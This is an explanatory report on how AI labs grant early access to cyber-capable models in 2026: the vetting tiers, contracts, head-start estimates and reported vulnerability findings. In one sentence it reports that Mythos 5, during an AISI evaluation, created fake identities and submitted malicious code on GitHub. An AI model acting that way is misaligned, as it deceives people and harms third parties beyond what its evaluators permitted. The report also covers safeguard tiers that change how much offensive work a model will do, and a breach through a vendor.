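# Who gets early access to cyber-capable AI models: commercial pressure, government influence and fair access

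## What is early access to a cyber-capable AI model?

Early access to an AI model means using it, or a less restricted version of it, before the public can. Who gets it matters most for cyber-capable models, which are good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to help attackers and defenders substantially. Since April 2026 the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have had to decide who should have such models first. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly given the strong version early to selected cloud companies, security firms, banks and government agencies, while the public gets a weaker version later or nothing.

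### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never intended. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that takes advantage of the mistake, for example to crash a server, copy a database or take control of a whole machine. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

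Such mistakes can survive for a long time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off the disputes of 2026, found both.

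Finding a vulnerability is only the first step of an attack. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and building an exploit has taken experts a lot of time. A proof of concept shows that a bug is real and reachable but does no harm by itself. The attacker still has to turn the bug into "primitives" (small, dependable powers over the target program) and combine several of them into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Mythos Preview built a complete attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, by chaining several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take over the machine.

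Defenders and attackers both look for a flaw, check that it is real and judge how bad it is, often by trying to exploit it, but defenders then write a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or from someone preparing to break into it. Filtering on the request alone either blocks both people or helps both, so labs have started to vet the person asking as well.

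Patches protect only those who install them, and Just Security points out that organisations commonly take weeks or months to do so. In the meantime, attackers can use the published patch to find the hole. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a test of how well models can turn a patch into an exploit. For each of 41 old bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, models received the faulty version and the patch and had to write a working exploit. Mythos Preview got its own code running inside V8 for 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model did so with the same test software, though one did so twice with proprietary tooling.

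### Measuring, defending and buying

Labs give outsiders early access for different reasons. In evaluation access, a government or an outside tester receives the model in order to measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview this way and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI cautioned that it could not tell from this test whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms.

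Defensive access lets an organisation use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software or in software it shares with others. The obvious candidates are organisations whose code many other people rely on, whereas an evaluator need not own any important software.

Any customer who pays and accepts the terms can get ordinary commercial access. At general release, a lab usually adds safeguards that block most hacking work. In a trusted-access programme, a lab vets applicants and gives those who pass more cyber capability than the public gets. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are examples.

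Real deals mix these purposes. JPMorganChase, the American bank, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026. Pat Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, called the project a chance to "evaluate next-generation AI tools", in a statement quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The bank also planned to use the model to defend its systems. It was a potential paying customer too, since Anthropic gave participants free credits for the trial period and set the price afterwards at $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Participants could reach the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also Glasswing partners.

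The bank's evaluation is a buyer's trial, much looser than AISI's testing. Readers cannot tell from the list of partners why each one was included. A bank might be there because a great deal depends on its software, because its assessment of the model would be useful, or because it would make a good customer.

### How Anthropic launched Mythos Preview

The public learned of Mythos earlier than Anthropic intended, when Fortune reported in March 2026 on a draft blog post that the company had accidentally left publicly accessible. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security firms then fell by 5 to 11 percent, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24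 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's internal systems.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to members of Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure widely used software. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited all of them to using the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

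The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one earlier model that its maker had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2. The concern then was about the unknown effects of a fluent text generator, while Anthropic's concern in 2026 was more specific. Anthropic argued in its *System Card* (2026) that the skills that made Mythos Preview valuable for defence would also speed up attacks if anyone could buy access to it. Cheng and colleagues name the model's ability to write exploits, rather than just find bugs, as one of the main motives for the limited launch. A wider release would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic did not have these yet and planned to try new ones on a weaker model first. It also expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to reach the same level soon, so defenders had to start at once.

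AISI independently found a step up over earlier models, which supports the first part of this argument. The rest was Anthropic's judgment, and two details make the decision a little less dramatic than the headlines. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. And Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). An even smaller group had already been trying it, and their feedback led Anthropic to launch it the way it did.

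OpenAI faced the same choice. On 5 February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale (Fortune, 2026). It sold the model broadly, with automated monitoring, and opened the trusted-access pilot for security professionals whose work the monitoring might obstruct. By April, a source told Axios, OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos that it would release only to a small set of companies.

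### The head start

Anthropic described the purpose of Glasswing, on a second page also titled *Project Glasswing*, as giving defenders a "head start". The idea is simple enough to write down. If a defender gets a capability on date $t_D$ and attackers get a similar one on date $t_A$, the head start is

$$h = t_A - t_D.$$

Early access helps a defender only to the extent that the head start $h$ leaves time to find the flaws, write the patches and install them. Each organisation has its own $t_D$ and therefore its own $h$, which can be negative if the organisation is admitted late.

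Graham told Axios in April that other companies would release models with similar powers in 6 to 18 months. If that range is counted from the launch on 7 April, organisations that Anthropic admitted on three different dates would have the following head starts.

| Date of admission | If rivals match Mythos Preview after 6 months | If they take 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 (launch) | 6 months | 18 months |
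| 2 June 2026 (first large expansion) | 4 months | 16 months |
| 9 November 2026 (release of Mythos 5.2) | minus 1 month | 11 months |

The table assumes that attackers catch up when a rival releases its model. They would catch up later if the rival's safeguards work, and sooner if a restricted model leaks. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) narrowed the estimate to 6 to 12 months for "many other AI companies".

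The low end of Graham's range looks about right for the labs themselves. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network in every completed run, though its defences were much stronger than those of the one in April. A typical run by the newer model cost $168, according to the figures in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and an attacker using the public version would have to get past them. That obstacle will shrink if open-weight models become as capable, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI thinks open-weight models may reach this level in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

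A defender who gets access late may still be patching when attackers already have similar tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the agency, these attacks exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers speed, persistence and low cost but no new abilities. This puts organisations that are slow to patch at risk, but it is weak evidence that attackers have anything like Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Few organisations that need months to install a patch will make that change quickly.

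Anthropic's security researchers expect defence to win in the long run because AI will help to write better software. In April, however, they warned that the transition "will be fraught", in a passage reproduced on skybrian's link blog. If they are right, who gets access first matters most during the transition.

Somebody has to set that order, which raises three questions. Do labs decide on security benefit alone, or also on revenue, rivalry with other labs and pressure from governments? Which countries and firms gain an advantage, and does it amount to favouritism, meaning access given or refused for reasons unrelated to security benefit or misuse risk? And what would a fair rule look like, given that admitting everyone at once would also admit attackers?

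### Main events, February to December 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and starts its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot.
- 24 February: Anthropic opens an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff.
- March: Fortune reveals that Mythos exists, and the US Defense Department designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk".
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
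- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing; hours later, CyberScoop reports, the Trump administration signs an executive order on AI security.
- 10 June: Mallett (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model*, reports the launch of a restricted Mythos model for the public.
- 23 June: The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI models specialised for cyber attacks are months away, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'*.
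- 27 June: Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reports that Anthropic is restoring access for selected organisations after a suspension earlier that month.
- 21 August: Anthropic lets business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without using the model directly, as it explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).
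- 6 October: Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moves Glasswing members into one of them.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations only, alongside Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- November: OpenAI describes the use of its cyber models by NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and several national agencies in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.
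- 1 December: AISI publishes its new results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC responds with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).
- 1 December: Verified US public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).
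- 1 December: OpenAI opens its cyber models to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud.
- 2 December: OpenAI promises eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026).

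## How do AI labs decide who gets in?

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose nearly all the users of Mythos Preview. Since October, any security team with a paid account has been able to apply for access to the model's successors. OpenAI and Google also take applications. The labs still decide who gets in, but they now spend less effort choosing customers and more on choosing which kinds of hacking work the safeguards will let each customer do.

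### Project Glasswing: membership by invitation

Anthropic named only the eleven launch partners in the first group. It described the other 40 or so as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Anthropic told only open-source maintainers how to apply for access, through a separate scheme called Claude for Open Source.

Anthropic gave more explanation for its June expansion, which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic looked for industries that the first group covered poorly, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code a lot of other organisations rely on. According to Anthropic, a successful attack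 on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That number is the closest thing to a published entry test for Glasswing, but it is a loose one. It is Anthropic's own estimate and covers only "most" partners. Anthropic published neither its method nor what counts as being affected, which could range from waiting an hour for a website to losing a bank account. Even so, a utility that supplies water to two million people would fall far short, while a company that sells control software to a hundred such utilities could pass. Anthropic was looking for places where one repair protects a great many people. That is a sensible use of a scarce tool if the repairs reach everyone downstream, including the small organisations with poor defences that had to rely on them.

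New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model. A non-disclosure agreement initially stopped partners from sharing vulnerabilities outside the group, but Anthropic later relaxed it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site citing Computing UK. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 additions. Two of them, NATO and ENISA, are publicly known because the Financial Times identified them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

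### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work its public safeguards hindered. From the spring, they could apply to have the safeguards loosened on Opus and Sonnet, the company's less restricted model families. The program had a single level of access. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described".

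On 6 October Anthropic merged this scheme with Glasswing and divided the result into three tiers. The details come from the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing, which appears in the table below, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A red team is a group that does this professionally, often by imitating a particular kind of attacker.

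| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real and exploitable | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
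| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so a lone bug hunter with a subscription can apply for a model family that about 50 organisations had in April. The bug hunter would still be restricted in what they could use it for. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, so the tier mostly determines how often the safeguards are triggered.

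Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 performed under Anthropic's different access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that each require a cyber operation in several stages. Anthropic ran each challenge five times per tier. With the ordinary public safeguards, the model got no further than the first prompt in any of the 50 trials. Under Defense Access, the safeguards cut off 46 trials and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they cut off none and the model completed 34. Moving from Defense Access to Red Team Access therefore increased the model's ability to carry out attacks far more than moving from the public version to Defense Access. The test does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, such as that of a hospital's security team, and Anthropic warns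 that even approved users may be wrongly refused.

#### What applicants must show

All applicants describe their security work and go through an identity check. Individuals need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says Persona, an identity-verification company, collects and holds both. Organisations add their legal name, address and registration number. They must also attest to certain security controls, because thieves would want access to an approved account. For Defense Access, these controls are multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacing API keys, the codes programs use to log in to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are banned.

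Red Team Access has much stricter requirements, and Anthropic has published lists of them. An in-house red team needs proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its lead, state its headcount, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply one piece of evidence of skill, which can be a professional certificate, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Small firms without one can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

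An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access will not let it do. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. It discourages most infrastructure operators from applying because it considers Defense Access suitable for them.

Glasswing members moved into this top tier without new approval for the models they were already using, though many of them presumably use those models to scan and patch code, not to attack systems such as power grids. One can object that Anthropic gave its first participants top-tier access automatically but made later applicants prove that they needed it. However, Glasswing members already had a lightly restricted Mythos, and a lower tier would have taken tools away in the middle of the repair work. That justifies a transition period but is a weaker argument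 for leaving them in the top tier indefinitely, and Anthropic has limited the exemption to current models.

#### Refusal, monitoring and removal

An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five things that can count against an applicant:

- its main business lies outside defence;
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does;
- it works in a legal environment where someone could divert the capability or compel the company to hand over access;
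- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers;
- it has asked for a tier whose requirements it does not meet.

The third and fourth of these have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. An honest security firm can fail because of the country it operates in or its clients. Both are relevant to misuse risk, so considering them is not in itself favouritism, but Anthropic has to judge them case by case and outsiders cannot check how it does so. In the later version, the passage on failed applications instead covers next steps, which are to keep using the public models and any lower tier already granted, and to reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

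Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated systems flag. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it when they join. Anthropic is also preparing a version in which eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference.

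Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation for serving customers without separate approval. An organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 seats loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Each administrator counts as a seat.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

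OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began with automated identity checks. In April OpenAI added further levels for customers willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and vulnerability research, and is generally available only to organisations.

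Anthropic gives every tier the same models but varies what it blocks. OpenAI varies both, according to its overview of the tiers. In the table below, "fewer refusals" means that the safeguards allow more security work, but never all of it.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
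| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue does not reduce refusals on the two Astra models that broke into AISI's hardened network unless the user's organisation also has Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Until then, other Blue users must choose between a stronger model with full safeguards and a weaker one without them.

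#### From the form to the first request

OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also use its strictest login settings and a physical security key that stores a credential nobody can copy; a passkey on a phone does not qualify. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Anyone who later switches the settings off, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval and must apply again. Daybreak is not available in every region.

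OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer procedure for companies. An administrator submits an application form. Persona then emails the company's contact to verify the business, after which OpenAI runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability. If OpenAI approves the application, it tells the company which tier, models, and users or projects the approval covers. The controls are off by default, so an administrator then has to switch them on for particular staff or for an internal project. Red requires single sign-on, and by default OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.

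OpenAI suggests a test that new members can use to check that their access works. The member asks the model for a working demonstration of a publicly known 2025 flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to run only on the member's own machine. If access is in place, the model may build the demonstration and confirm that it fails against the patched version. If not, the model may decline and offer a program that only detects the flaw. OpenAI doesn't guarantee either result.

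OpenAI lists four factors it uses to decide who gets access: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last could favour either the maintainer of an obscure but essential library or a big security vendor with many customers. OpenAI has not published how it weighs the factors, so applicants cannot tell which. It does say that a contract or purchase alone cannot guarantee access.

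#### The contract

OpenAI's terms for organisations, which still use the older name Trusted Access for Cyber, put most of the risk on the customer. The customer must provide entirely correct information in its application and report any material change to it. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. If somebody uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the customer pays OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if their law forbids such promises.

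OpenAI may also take any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion, to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. The word "business" is troublesome because a customer could read it as permission for OpenAI to drop clients for commercial reasons. OpenAI's best defence would be that it must be able to cut off a stolen account within minutes, before it can prove what the thief intended. That explains why the power is broad and can be used quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving a customer without an explanation afterwards.

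Government users face additional terms. They must use their access to support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. They may not use it for offensive operations, which is a real restriction for an intelligence agency, or for general corporate security or commercial product development. Contractors may use it only within the approved government work. In September, OpenAI promised to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States as part of a package that includes Daybreak Blue, and these bodies can ask for Red. Private applicants have no comparable blanket approval.

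OpenAI's scheme is less explicit about monitoring than Anthropic's. Approval does not change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data, and companies that want none kept must arrange that separately. For GPT-6 Cyber, they generally also need a set-up called Private Safety Processing.

### Google and Microsoft

When Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, it reserved the model for governments and "trusted partners" (Google DeepMind, 2026). It published no selection criteria at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

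Since September, Google has had a formal programme, Fairwind, with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Priority goes to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and makers of core technology platforms, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Partners use the model inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws. Only their internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing staff may use it, and partners must track what those staff do. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Applications go through the Google Cloud account team, so a company must become a customer before it can apply.

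Microsoft's scheme differs in that it controls access to a system, codenamed MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several models. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that a small set of customers were trying it in a private preview in May. Microsoft expanded the preview in June. Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model. If so, a lab that restricts only the model protects only part of the capability. Microsoft's *Partners engaged in shaping AI security* names several of the participating security firms, including Accenture.

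### A hospital's software supplier applies

A hypothetical 30-person company writes the patient-records software for a regional hospital. Its developers suspect that a flaw in the login page would let a stranger read the records. They want to confirm the flaw in their own code, attack a test copy of the product as a real intruder would, and check the hospital's live installation.

This company would not have qualified for Glasswing, since nobody would estimate that an attack on it could affect 100 million people. It may not need approval for the first task, because Anthropic's public models will review code and patch known problems, and business customers on the right plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product. But the safeguards block the developers' requests for proof that the flaw is exploitable.

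The company then applies to Anthropic for Defense Access as a business. An owner of the account submits the registration details, a description of the work and the attestation about logins and keys, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. If the company uses Claude through a cloud provider, it gets Mythos about five business days later. At OpenAI, an administrator applies for Daybreak Blue by filling in the form and waiting for Persona's email. The onboarding guide gives no target time for a decision. Approval would mean fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. Either route would probably be enough to confirm one bug.

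Getting access for the mock attack is harder. With 30 employees, the company is unlikely to have a red team, let alone a certificate and a bug bounty that has run for a year. Anthropic advises that the outside testing firm apply instead. That firm would need approval for its own tier and a second approval to work for clients. OpenAI would decide separately on access to Daybreak Red, and its guides name no certificate that would be enough for approval.

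The rules for the live check depend on who runs the servers. If the supplier hosts the records system, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the check as internal work on the supplier's own infrastructure. If the hospital hosts it, Anthropic classes the check as external use. The supplier can register it as a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI allows tests on other people's systems with the owner's explicit permission, but it rules out security services for customers under ordinary Daybreak approval and directs companies to a partner programme. The simplest solution may be for the hospital itself to apply to Anthropic, because operators of critical infrastructure of any size qualify for Defense Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación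 cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, includes regional hospitals among its examples.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires applicants to state whether they are a government entity or work in direct support of one. If the hospital is public, the supplier might reasonably answer yes. If OpenAI then applied its government terms, the supplier could use the access for the approved hospital work but not to develop the commercial product that contains the flaw.

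The supplier should also read the indemnity. If an employee's key leaks and a criminal uses it to break into another company, that company could sue OpenAI, and the supplier might owe the whole bill. A large bank can absorb that risk, but a 30-person firm may need to ask its insurer.

### What the labs publish

Applicants can learn a fair amount about what to prepare, especially from Anthropic's lists for Red Team Access, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether two similar applicants received the same answer. The labs have decent reasons for withholding some of this information. A full member list would help attackers choose targets, and a detailed explanation of a refusal would teach impostors how to pass. Labs could still publish how many applications they refuse, by country or type of organisation, but the programme pages of Anthropic and OpenAI don't include these figures.

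| | Project Glasswing (until October) | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Critical software, and an estimate of 100 million people affected for most members; no method | Eligible groups and security controls for each tier, with detailed evidence lists for Red Team Access | Four broad factors, and exact account rules for individuals | Three priority groups and a background check; no thresholds |
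| Reasons for refusal | None in the announcements | Five general grounds in the early October version of the page | General factors only; Support cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification | None in the launch post |
| Appeal | None in the announcements | No appeal on the programme page; a new application after seven days | Sometimes a second attempt at verification; Support cannot override the result | None in the launch post |
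| Members | Eleven launch partners; Anthropic declined to name the 150 it added in June | No list on the programme page | No list on the help pages | A total of more than 650, with the logos of some |

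## Does a head start for a few organisations protect everyone else?

The main security argument for giving a cyber-capable model to a few organisations first is that their repairs can also protect others who use the same software. For example, a hospital that never gets access to Mythos might still run Linux servers and read its records in Firefox. If a Glasswing partner repairs those programs, the hospital benefits too, provided it installs the updates. The other argument is that a lab can vet and watch 50 users more easily than a million. If both arguments fail, it is much harder to explain a lab's choice of partners by anything except money, politics or friendship.

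### Why a short list might help outsiders

Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found while scanning open-source software, the free shared code on which most other software depends. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which an attacker could have used to run a convincing fake of a bank's site. wolfSSL's developers have released a patch, which people can benefit from without having access to Mythos.

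The argument about watching users depends on the lab's alternatives. In May, by Anthropic's account, no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so a short list was the only way to let defenders use the model. The argument has weakened since, because by October Anthropic's public safeguards were blocking every trial on CyScenarioBench. A lab can now sell a strong model widely and vet only the customers who want to do dangerous work.

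Outsiders can gain access even when only a few organisations are approved. One group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and stricter vetting of the partners would not have stopped it. Vetting users also does not guarantee that the model will act safely. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

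### What the partners found

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

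The 10,000 is a total across the partners, and Anthropic gave only a few examples of the flaws it includes. It explained that developers normally keep a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch, so that users have time to update. That was a sound reason in May, but it applies to fewer of those first findings each month as these periods end.

The larger figure, reported in October, was at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners had found in their systems between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the partners' figure comes from a survey that produced 33 reports, and that the organisations sorted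 their findings in different ways.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, so roughly one in six replied to the survey. Assuming that the others found as much as those who replied would give a factor of five or six. Anthropic may have reached its estimate another way, but if it used this method, the estimate is generous, since organisations with a lot to show are probably more willing to fill in a survey.

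Some organisations report how much code they covered. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories (separate collections of code) with Mythos 5 in three days in August, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen reviewed 138 repositories in 12 days. Both reviews were fast, but any flaws they found still had to be fixed. When Apache published its account, it was still passing the results to the projects that own the code, and repairs were under way.

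All of these numbers come from Anthropic or from organisations it gave early access, and they have no comparison group. A proper test would give Mythos to half of a set of similar organisations and the best public model to the other half, with the same staff and budget, and count the vulnerabilities each half fixed. Mozilla's comparison comes closest because both searches covered the same browser, but Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search.

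Part of the gain probably did not require a restricted model. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for them.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier goes further. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Mozilla's result is evidence against his first claim, but it comes from a single program. The tests by AISI and by Cheng and colleagues do not settle the question, because they mainly measured how well models attack systems and write exploits. Mythos could be far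 ahead at exploiting flaws and only somewhat ahead at finding them. In that case, restricting it kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but defenders without access lost less than the publicity suggested.

### How much of it anyone has fixed

Organisations had released more than 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and partners have had time to fix more since.

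Anthropic publishes a dashboard, so outsiders can follow the open-source part in more detail. Alan Coopersmith posted the May figures to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
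| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
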